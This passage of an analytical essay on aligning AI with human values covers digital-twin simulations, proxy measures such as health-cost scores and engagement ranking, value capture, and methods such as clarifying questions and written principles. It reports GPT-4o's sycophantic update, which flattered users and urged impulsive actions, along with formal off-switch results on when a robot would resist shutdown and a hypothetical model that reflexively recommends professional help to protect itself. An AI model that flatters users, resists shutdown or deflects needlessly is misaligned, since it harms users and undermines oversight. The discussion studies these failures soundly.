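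Training on other people's answers did not make up for missing information about the individual. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Given only demographic facts about each new person, the trained model reached 62.2%. Given that person's interview and survey answers, it reached 75.2%, compared with 69.0% for the same model without the extra training.

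More detail brought diminishing returns. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A short conversation may still not be enough, because accuracy is averaged over many ordinary questions and could hide the loss of a single fact that reverses one important answer. If the woman in the hospital case mentioned her father's violence only once in a two-hour interview, deleting 80% of the transcript would probably remove that mention but have little effect on predictions about her confidence in banks.

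Interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions in one part of the study. Participants played games in which they divided real money or decided whether to trust and cooperate with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used demographic facts missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and those that used interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so there were stable individual differences to predict. The simulations favoured whatever earned the most money more than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

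Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the method. Three founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and another holds shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have made the code public and let other academics apply for the survey data, but not the interviews.

### Digital twins in unfamiliar situations

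Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their digital twins are language models that each receive a large amount of information about one person and answer as that person. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. They then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes and covered topics including hiring by algorithm, privacy, luxury goods and whether to share a particular news article.

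The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the gap between a person's answer and her twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the average from 1. If she answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. Any method can look accurate on this measure, since even random answers score 0.63. The researchers also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too.

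| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the demographic facts improved the correlation but did not significantly improve accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with full information might answer 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point in both cases, but only the second pair's answers put the two people in the right order.

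A chatbot would need to tell the two daughters in the hospital case apart, so correlation is the more relevant measure here. A correlation of 0.20 is low. If the answers follow bell curves, twins would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the person it was imitating.

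The two studies used different models. Peng and colleagues ran their main analysis on GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but none beat GPT-4.1 overall. Nobody appears to have tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the 19 studies, so newer models might still do better.

A more likely explanation is that some records bore more closely on the questions than others. Someone's views on abortion or religion help predict her answers elsewhere in the General Social Survey. Her score on a personality test is less useful for predicting whether she will share a particular article. Even Park and colleagues, who report better results, say that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict how someone exercises. A long record can still lack the context that a particular question needs, so the length of a user's file is a poor guide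 to how well a system can predict her answers or behavior.

The studies also agree that demographic facts do little to distinguish individuals. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from such facts agreed with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, but with the person only 61% of the time. When interviews and surveys were added, the simulations agreed with that model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Peng's twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. In Park's simulations, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education was 6.9 percentage points with demographic facts and 2.7 with interviews and surveys. Simulations based on stereotypes appear to be less accurate for some groups than for others, and asking people about themselves seems to reduce the difference.

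### Answers that change with the wording

The tests of average judgments asked each model the same question in the same words. A model could do well on such a test and still give different advice when a user rephrases her question. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, a bias the people in the study did not show. Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite could therefore reverse a model's advice. The models also favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did.

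Suppose a chatbot answers "no" to such questions 70% of the time, whatever they are about. If the woman asks "Should I visit my father?", it will advise a visit 30% of the time. If she asks "Should I stay away from my father?" in the same situation, it will in effect advise a visit 70% of the time.

Human judgments change with the wording too, as the annotators' inconsistent ratings showed. But people's biases differ, and some cancel out in a large group, whereas everyone who uses the same chatbot meets the same bias. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the bias. If so, training meant to teach a model what people value can also teach it habits unrelated to values.

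Peng and colleagues found a related dependence on familiar material. People tend to stick with an option already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had picked up the published result from their training data. A model can therefore appear to predict human behaviour when it is repeating what psychologists have written about it, and researchers need new questions to tell the difference.

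### From prediction to action

Predicting what someone would do is not enough to decide what to do for her. A perfect simulation of the daughter who dreads hospitals might send the short message, but even a correct prediction would not show whether sending it was what she wanted or a mistake. A system that acted on the prediction alone would copy her mistakes along with her values.

People's sense that a system understands them is also an unreliable check. In the month-long chatbot study, Yun and colleagues asked participants to examine the values the model had drawn from their conversations, replies it had written in their name, and its explanations. Participants objected when the model overemphasized something they had mentioned in passing, missed a cultural nuance, or relied on a stock character. They were most willing to accept a reply in their name when it matched both what they would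 have said and how strongly they would have said it.

In one explanation, the model confidently concluded that a user had not voted because the user had complained of being bored at work on election day. It then prepared to speak as someone who hadn't voted. The guess may have been right, but the complaint was weak evidence for it. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding someone to mislead them. Most of their participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so such a system might easily gain people's trust.

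People may judge a model's conduct differently from a person's when the model acts for someone. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Participants rated the divisions as less socially appropriate overall when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when a person did, but they considered the same division the most appropriate in both cases. A model that had learned perfectly how people judge one another could therefore identify that division, but it would underestimate how much people would object if it chose a different one.

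## What happened when deployed systems optimised a recorded stand-in

An organisation that deploys a model has to choose what it should predict or increase, and usually picks something it already records. The hospitals, universities and companies discussed here each cared about something they did not record, so they used a convenient substitute.

### Health-care costs as a measure of need

Many large US health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex health needs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes a widely used algorithm that gave each patient a risk score to guide enrolment. Scores in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified patients for the programme, while doctors had a say for patients from the 55th to the 96th.

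In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm in commercial use that scored patients by the predicted future cost of their care. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, but the researchers had detailed data on this one and could compare patients' scores with how ill they were. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients.

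The algorithm predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients had less access to treatment, so hospitals spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. If costs were proportional to the number of illnesses, 26% more illness at the same cost would mean that spending per illness was 1/1.26, or about 79%, of that for white patients. Even a perfect forecast of costs would then understate Black patients' needs, and training on millions more bills would not correct the error.

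Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers swapped healthier patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains. This raised the share to 46.5%.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they replaced cost with a target that combined predicted costs and predicted chronic conditions. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new target reduced this gap by more than four-fifths. That reduction reflects a change in how patients were scored, so it does not show how much their health would improve.

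The hospitals' records already contained better evidence of need, but the designers had chosen the wrong part of them to predict. The case therefore supports the claim that a record can omit what matters, but counts against the claim that the omission must be permanent. The new target may have a milder form of the same defect, because a chronic condition enters the data only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

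### Graduation as a measure of student success

Universities use data on past students to predict which current ones will succeed, and the predictions can guide admissions, mentoring or financial aid. Success might mean good grades, a high salary, the respect of fellow students or a prestigious employer. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) uses the choice of definition as a running example. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen calls it a real-world case in which administrators typically defined success by graduation and drop-out rates, not mental health or rich social experiences. Fazelpour and Danks say that universities worldwide are building such models, but they name no university and report no results, so their example is an argument about what could go wrong.

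The argument is still useful because it shows that the quality of a measure depends on how people use it. Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year that fade by the second. A model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades. Choosing first-year grades harms these students if the university uses the prediction to decide whom to admit, but may help them if it uses the prediction to decide who gets tutoring.

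Using graduation as the measure also misses students who struggle but stay. A tutor looking for students with low grades would get the wrong names from a model trained to predict who will drop out, and might not notice if the software labelled its predictions only "student success". People may also respond to the measure. If support goes only to students below a certain average, a student just above it has a reason to let her grades slip.

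Researchers have found racial disparities in models that predict student success. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* describes models trained on national survey data, with success defined as earning a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara and colleagues (2023) found that models of college success were less accurate for racially minoritised students, and that common methods of reducing bias generally did not remove the disparities. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023) found that using predictions of course and degree completion at community colleges could give Black students at risk of failing less help than white students at lower risk.

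These are errors in predicting the recorded outcome. The health-cost algorithm instead predicted costs well for both groups, but cost was a poor measure of need. A university could predict perfectly who will graduate and still not know whether its graduates had become wiser or more curious. Nguyen says that no large dataset records such changes. That is a reason to doubt that universities will soon have a better target, but nobody in this discussion tried to build one and failed. A university could try interviewing its students some years after they left.

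### Clicks and stated wishes on Twitter

Much of the data that social media companies hold about their users records what people did, not what they thought of it afterwards. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to one, reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Treating engagement as a sign of what people want assumes that they engage only with things they are glad to see.

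In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

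The differences below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers typically vary. A positive figure means the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose scored higher than the most recent tweets.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
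| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so the audit does not support the complaint that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. The complaint fits political tweets better, though the difference is modest. If the answers followed bell curves, a gap of 0.18 would mean that users preferred a random recent political tweet to a random political tweet chosen by the algorithm about 55% of the time.

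Milli and colleagues then simulated a fix. From the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading Twitter's selection.

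A further adjustment worked better. When a user wanted two tweets equally, the researchers favoured the one without political hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But this rule came from the researchers' view of what is good for public life, not from users' answers. Asking users what they wanted corrected one fault in their click data, but someone still had to decide whether to respect their wish to avoid opponents as much as their wish to avoid anger.

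Nobody saw these alternative timelines on Twitter. The simulated timelines drew on only about twenty tweets, and engagement ranking had already selected half of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more often Democrats. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political sides.

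### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. The company wanted helpful replies, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people may also give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. The click records how a person felt about a reply at one moment and leaves out whether the advice helped them later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term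 feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The buttons were not the only cause, as the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training adds the feedback score with weight w, the flattering reply wins when

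0.6 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.2w,

which is when w exceeds about 0.57. Two changes that each have the effect of raising w by 0.3 would pass separate tests, because neither would alter which reply wins. Together they would make the flattering one win.

OpenAI's checks before release had much the same blind spot as the training. It tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between replies and how they used the product. The results were good, and so were those of its automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

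OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday, early use had made its sycophancy clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It also promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let testers' impressions block a release even when metrics looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky.

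Restoring the old model removed the immediate harm but did not produce a better measure of helpfulness. A test for flattery would catch this fault if it recurred, but the next fault might be one nobody had thought to measure. The explanation also comes entirely from OpenAI, which published no experiment separating the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

### When the measure changes what people value

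In all these cases, people's values stay the same while a system pursues something else. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) argues that a measure can also change the values themselves, and sets out three conditions for this. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or expressed as a number. Third, that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their own circumstances.

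C. Thi Nguyen's opening example is a couple on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbit counts. They probably never decided that walking mattered more than music or their friends. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about. When his book *The Score* came out in January 2026, Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quoted a podcast in which he described how "the simplified version takes over".

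A person can use a simple measure without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel better in her body may aim for 10,000 steps a day, ask after three months whether she does feel better, and change the target if she doesn't. She is still judging the target by her broader idea of health. In what Nguyen calls application capture, she would continue to say that she valued health but would judge each day by her step count.

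His main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine US News and World Report began ranking law schools, applicants read about the schools' different missions, talked to people and visited. Some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby. The ranking depended mostly on students' grades, their test scores and how many graduates found jobs. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most gave up their missions.

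The schools may only have been responding to incentives. Nguyen thinks many of the students were captured, because Espeland and Sauder found in applicants' online discussions that most seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake. This is plausible but hard to establish, since employers care about rankings too. An applicant who writes that she wants "the best school" may have absorbed the magazine's values, or she may mean the school most likely to get her a job.

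If capture does occur, agreement between people's choices and their stated wishes is a poor check on a measure. A captured applicant chooses the highest-ranked school and says this is what she wants, so a model trained on the ranking would predict both perfectly. Her choice and her stated wish would agree because the ranking had changed what she wanted. Application capture would be easier to detect, since what she said she valued would still differ from what she did.

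Nguyen does not think better measures would solve the problem, because an institution needs a measure that different people can apply in the same way, so individuals cannot adjust it. He describes taking up rock climbing and being miserable when he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, then happier once he aimed to climb elegantly. A more accurate scale would not have helped, because he had learned from experience that difficulty was the wrong goal for him. Likewise, counting chronic illnesses gave hospitals a fairer way to allocate care, but it would be strange for a patient to organise her life around that count.

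Nguyen accepts that people always get their values from somewhere, that a Fitbit can help someone who would otherwise stay on the sofa, and that value capture is not always wrong. He argues that its drawback is that people don't adjust the values they take on. The friend who introduced him to jazz, he says, would have been disappointed if ten years later he still valued exactly what she did.

He also thinks that groups can be captured when their members agree that they care about something vague, such as curiosity, but decide each case by whatever clear figures they have. OpenAI's decision to release the update resembles this. The company says that it values people's welfare, and its testers had a vague worry, but it went with the favourable test results. A single decision that the company soon reversed is weak evidence of capture, though it does show how people can give clear figures more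 weight than a doubt they can't put into words.

### How far the cases support a general claim

The evidence for these failures is uneven. Obermeyer and colleagues measured both the gap in a working system and the effect of changing its target. Milli and colleagues measured a gap but only simulated the repair. OpenAI saw its model go wrong and offered an explanation that outsiders cannot check. The student-success example and most of Nguyen's examples show how a failure could happen, or probably did, but not how large or common it is.

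Only in the health-cost case did a better measure clearly fix most of the problem. Hospitals had an independent record of illness, and most people agree that sicker patients need more care. A second record also existed for Twitter, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it was better. Nobody in these cases produced an adequate measure of helpfulness or a good education, but that doesn't show that none could exist. OpenAI had spent only days on the problem when it published its account, and Fazelpour and Danks were not trying to solve it.

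Even the well-measured cases don't show that people would be better off without the systems. Obermeyer and colleagues compared one prediction target with another, but didn't compare the algorithm with doctors choosing patients unaided. Fazelpour and Danks point out that a biased algorithm can still be better than the human practice it replaces.

Such cases also don't show how often a recorded stand-in fails, because people tend to investigate and write about systems that go wrong. If 1,000 organisations used convenient measures and 990 had no trouble, the published cases might still come almost entirely from the other ten. A mathematical result such as the omitted-features theorem can describe conditions under which leaving something out does harm, but it can't show how often stand-ins fail in practice.

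There is also a bias in the other direction. People noticed each documented gap because they could compare the record with something else, such as patients' illnesses, users' answers or testers' unease. If an organisation has only one record and nobody outside can see its data, the same kind of failure would look like success.

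## How a system can act when its records are incomplete

A developer who knows that a system's records are incomplete must still decide how the system should act. The developer can collect richer records, have the system ask questions, give it written principles, hold it to the norms of a role, or leave some decisions to the people they affect. The first two options are meant to recover the missing information, while the others are meant mainly to make the system behave acceptably without it.

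### Recording reasons as well as choices

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed a procedure called moral graph elicitation, which records what people pay attention to when they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. For example, a person picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses something she values.

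In a trial of the procedure, a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, each about one of three questions, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If participants replied with slogans, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had looked for when making them. It then listed those things on a "values card" that each participant could edit. Two people who both say they value honesty can end up with different cards because one pays attention to how far the evidence supports her claims and the other to how her words might mislead.

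GPT-4 next wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's and labelled it with a context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, an algorithm that Google first used for web pages, which gives a card more credit if the cards pointing to it rank highly. If one arrow runs from card B to card A and another from A to card D, PageRank with its usual settings gives D about 47% of the credit, A 34% and B 18%, although A and D each have one arrow pointing to them.

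This lets a minority's insight rise in the ranking. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario. In a follow-up survey, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, which shows that they accepted the process but not that its results were wise.

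The stories are the weakest part of the method because Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that participants may partly have been agreeing with a well-told story. They also report that participants endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%), and take this as a sign that the values generalise. It could equally mean that the cards were too general to distinguish a pregnant girl's situation from that of a boy who won't do his homework. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph.

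For the hospital message, a moral graph might contain the advice that it is wiser to support someone who has made a painful decision than to reopen the decision. That would supply the reasons missing from an annotator's mark and the kind of situation in which they apply, but it would not identify which of the two daughters was typing.

All three researchers later generalized the idea with a larger group. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a preference ordering can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not the reasons that might help them agree. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. A model might, for instance, admit only criteria that are part of living well, or only values that people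 have tested in real moral situations. It might also require a new value to correct an error in an older one.

Such restrictions would help a system distinguish a wish for company from compulsive scrolling. But somebody has to choose them. An interviewer who treats wealth only as a means will misdescribe a person who sees building up the family business as part of a good life. Edelman and colleagues accept that they are taking a stance on what values are, and describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

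The Re³Culture dataset provides better evidence that values can be recorded in concrete situations. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values. They also chose realistic questions they considered culturally important, ranked the values relevant to each one, and wrote an answer.

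When two values were at stake in a situation, a participant's questionnaire matched the order in which they ranked them about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model translated people's rankings into Schwartz's categories and any mistakes would pull the result towards chance. The researchers also kept only questions on which reasonable people might set different priorities. Even so, priorities changed with the subject. Averaged across the four cultures, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and justice, while self-direction weighed about three times as much as conformity in those about personal life choices.

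Yao and colleagues also examined why people in the PRISM dataset preferred one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of people's explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A reward model trained on such choices would learn mostly about qualities other than values. The rankings in Re³Culture are more direct evidence of what people value. A language model judged 95.3% of the written answers consistent with the participants' rankings, and 84.5% after the researchers swapped the top two values. Some agreement was inevitable because each participant produced the ranking and the answer together. The modest drop also suggests that many answers fit either order.

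People's rankings were most alike within the same culture and subject, so a developer could reuse them for related questions. But demographic groups within a culture differed, on average, nearly as much as cultures differed from each other (0.306 and 0.354 on the researchers' scale). A system advising a Singaporean daughter about family duty could therefore use a record of what Singaporeans say only as a starting point.

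### Asking before acting

A system that lacks a fact about its user can often ask for it. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalized this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot therefore does better by treating the person's words and actions as evidence about their goal than by pursuing a fixed guess.

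Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much its answer could improve the robot's choice:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after hearing the answer − expected value of the best action now.

Suppose a chatbot is about to send the hospital message itself. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the woman has settled her decision and a 20% chance that she is unsure, and the outcomes have these invented values:

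| | Send the short message | Send the warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided (80%) | 10 | −10 |
| She is unsure (20%) | −30 | 10 |
| Average | 2 | −6 |

If the chatbot doesn't ask, its best choice is to send the short message, which averages 2. If it asks whether she has made up her mind and she answers truthfully, it can choose correctly every time and get 10. Asking therefore adds 8, so the chatbot should ask even if her annoyance at the question subtracts 1.

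People don't always know the answer or give it truthfully. If half of the unsure women say that they have decided, the average after asking falls to 6 and the question is worth 4. Asking is still better than not asking, but the chatbot now sends the wrong message to one woman in ten. The calculation is also limited to possibilities that the designer included. If nobody considered that the brother might read the message aloud at the bedside, the chatbot will assign no value to asking who else will hear it.

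The same reasoning applies to whether a robot will let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows that a robot unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to let a person switch it off, because it can learn about the plan from her decision. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable. Ryan Carey later constructed cases in which the robot had no such reason, because its assumptions about possible rewards were wrong. These results concern small formal models and do not establish that a chatbot will have useful uncertainty.

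ClarifyDelphi (Pyatkin et al., 2023) is a language model trained to ask for missing context about an act. It builds on Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments of briefly described acts. Given "lying to a friend", ClarifyDelphi might ask why the person lied, because lying to protect the friend's life could be acceptable. During training, a model generated possible answers to each question, Delphi judged the act given each answer, and ClarifyDelphi received more reward the more those judgments diverged. Human raters found its questions more relevant and informative than those of competing systems. However, the method can find only missing facts that change Delphi's judgment, and it does not account for the burden its questions place on the user.

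*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask questions that helped it write better replies. After two rounds of training, its replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The users were language models playing characters with hidden preferences, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with people who are tired, ashamed or unwilling to discuss a private matter.

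Edelman and colleagues argue that clarifying questions only defer the problem, because a system without an account of values cannot tell when it has understood someone's values adequately. This is a fair objection to asking "What matters to you?" and treating the reply as the answer, but it has less force against narrow questions. For example, a chatbot doesn't need a theory of value to find out whether a woman has already told her family that she isn't coming. A more practical worry is that what users disclose may not be enough, which the study of personal advice by Kempermann and colleagues supports.

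### Written principles and judgment in the moment

Developers can also write down what they want from a model and train it to apply that text in any conversation. Anthropic has done this since *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model compared replies using written principles, and its judgments replaced human labels about harm. Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human feedback. This shows that a text can influence a model's behavior, but not that the model will apply it wisely in unusual cases.

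The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains reasons. Anthropic writes that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules cannot cover every situation. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where an error would be so severe that predictability matters more. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this does the person no good. Such a model might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping the person.

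OpenAI's Model Spec contains some rules that always hold and many defaults that the business using the model or the user can override. It also tells the model to consider what a user probably intends, state its assumptions, and ask a clarifying question where appropriate.

Both documents give the developer's reasons and priorities, which comparisons lose. They also let the model use everything a user has said, including details nobody foresaw, which fits Dourish's point that relevance emerges during an activity. McDowell's doubts about codifying virtue are only a weak objection to them, since neither company expects the model to deduce each reply from the text.

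The documents cannot supply a fact about the user. Because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response as a policy for all of them. In the table above, that response is the short message, which has an average of 2. It is the best reply when Claude cannot tell the women apart, but it fails one in five of them.

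Critics add that a text leaves too much open to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues describe a student who asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them, and a clause added later to prevent one error may cause another. Klingefjord and colleagues cite principles from a public consultation, including that the AI "should be fun". The criticism fits short lists of slogans better than documents that explain how to weigh one consideration against another. Even with longer explanations, people still need to check the model's conduct, because they can inspect the text but cannot see how the model interprets it. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that relying on a model's own understanding of a word like "wise" might work, but they worry that nobody would then know which values it was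 applying.

### Norms for a role

The responses so far mostly treat the missing context as something about the user, or about the reasons behind people's judgments. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers have been trying to align AI with the wrong thing. They use "preferentist" for the view that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences and that an aligned system should satisfy those preferences too, whether they are one person's or many people's combined.

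One objection to relying on preferences is that people construct them out of reasons and values, so a preference on its own leaves out why someone holds it. Preferences also change, and they conflict from one context to another, so it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy. Expected utility theory, which describes a rational agent as maximising the average value of outcomes, does not help to choose among them. It requires preferences to be consistent but does not rule any out as unacceptable, so a father who steadily wants to frighten his daughter into obedience meets its conditions.

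Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each system to normative standards that suit its social role and that all its stakeholders have negotiated. A tool with a narrow task would follow the criteria for that task, and a general chatbot would follow the ideal of a good assistant. In the hospital case, a writing aid inside an email program might properly write the short message and offer no opinion on it. A counselling service might first ask how the woman felt about refusing. A messaging system run by the hospital would also have some obligation to the father.

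A role thus supplies the purpose of an exchange, which a transcript often omits, and developers can know the role without learning anything private. For example, Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses and doctors follow the same principles of medical ethics, but nurses may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients while doctors concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. A dataset that pooled their preferences could hide this difference.

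The case for role norms is philosophical so far, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they do not aim to argue decisively for any single thesis. Some experimental results are consistent with it. In the dictator game, people judged a model's choices more harshly than a person's. In Re³Culture, what participants personally endorsed was similar but not identical to what they thought their community expected. A developer who wants to know the norms for a role therefore has to ask about them directly, because answers about personal preferences will not fully reveal them.

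Norms are, in a loose sense, preferences about how systems should behave, but pooling them with everything else people want mixes two kinds of judgment. Someone might like her tax software to hide part of her income and yet agree that tax software should not do so. A developer who recorded only the first attitude would build software that behaves in a way she agrees is wrong.

A more serious reply is that if people with unacceptable values negotiate the standards, the procedure may endorse those values. In a family where the father has always had his way, for example, the negotiated standards may favor him. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferentism, but holds that the deeper problem is preferences that are coherent and locally legitimate yet still damage society. It therefore proposes a floor of non-negotiable requirements, and accepts that this would rule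 out many preferences that people really have. But somebody must decide where the floor lies, and people can dispute whose values should count in that decision too.

Role norms also give little guidance in the situations where chatbots are most widely useful. The norms for a good assistant rule out flattery and deceit, but they do not determine which of two honest messages suits a particular daughter. In that case, the best norm may be to ask her or let her choose.

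### Leaving the choice to the people affected

Sometimes asking for more facts would not help, because the facts do not favour either option. Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument suggests that some options are on a par. In *Hard Choices* (2017) and related papers, she argues that when the reasons given by the world do not settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Someone who would be equally justified in working as a lawyer or a cellist may make herself into a cellist by committing to that life.

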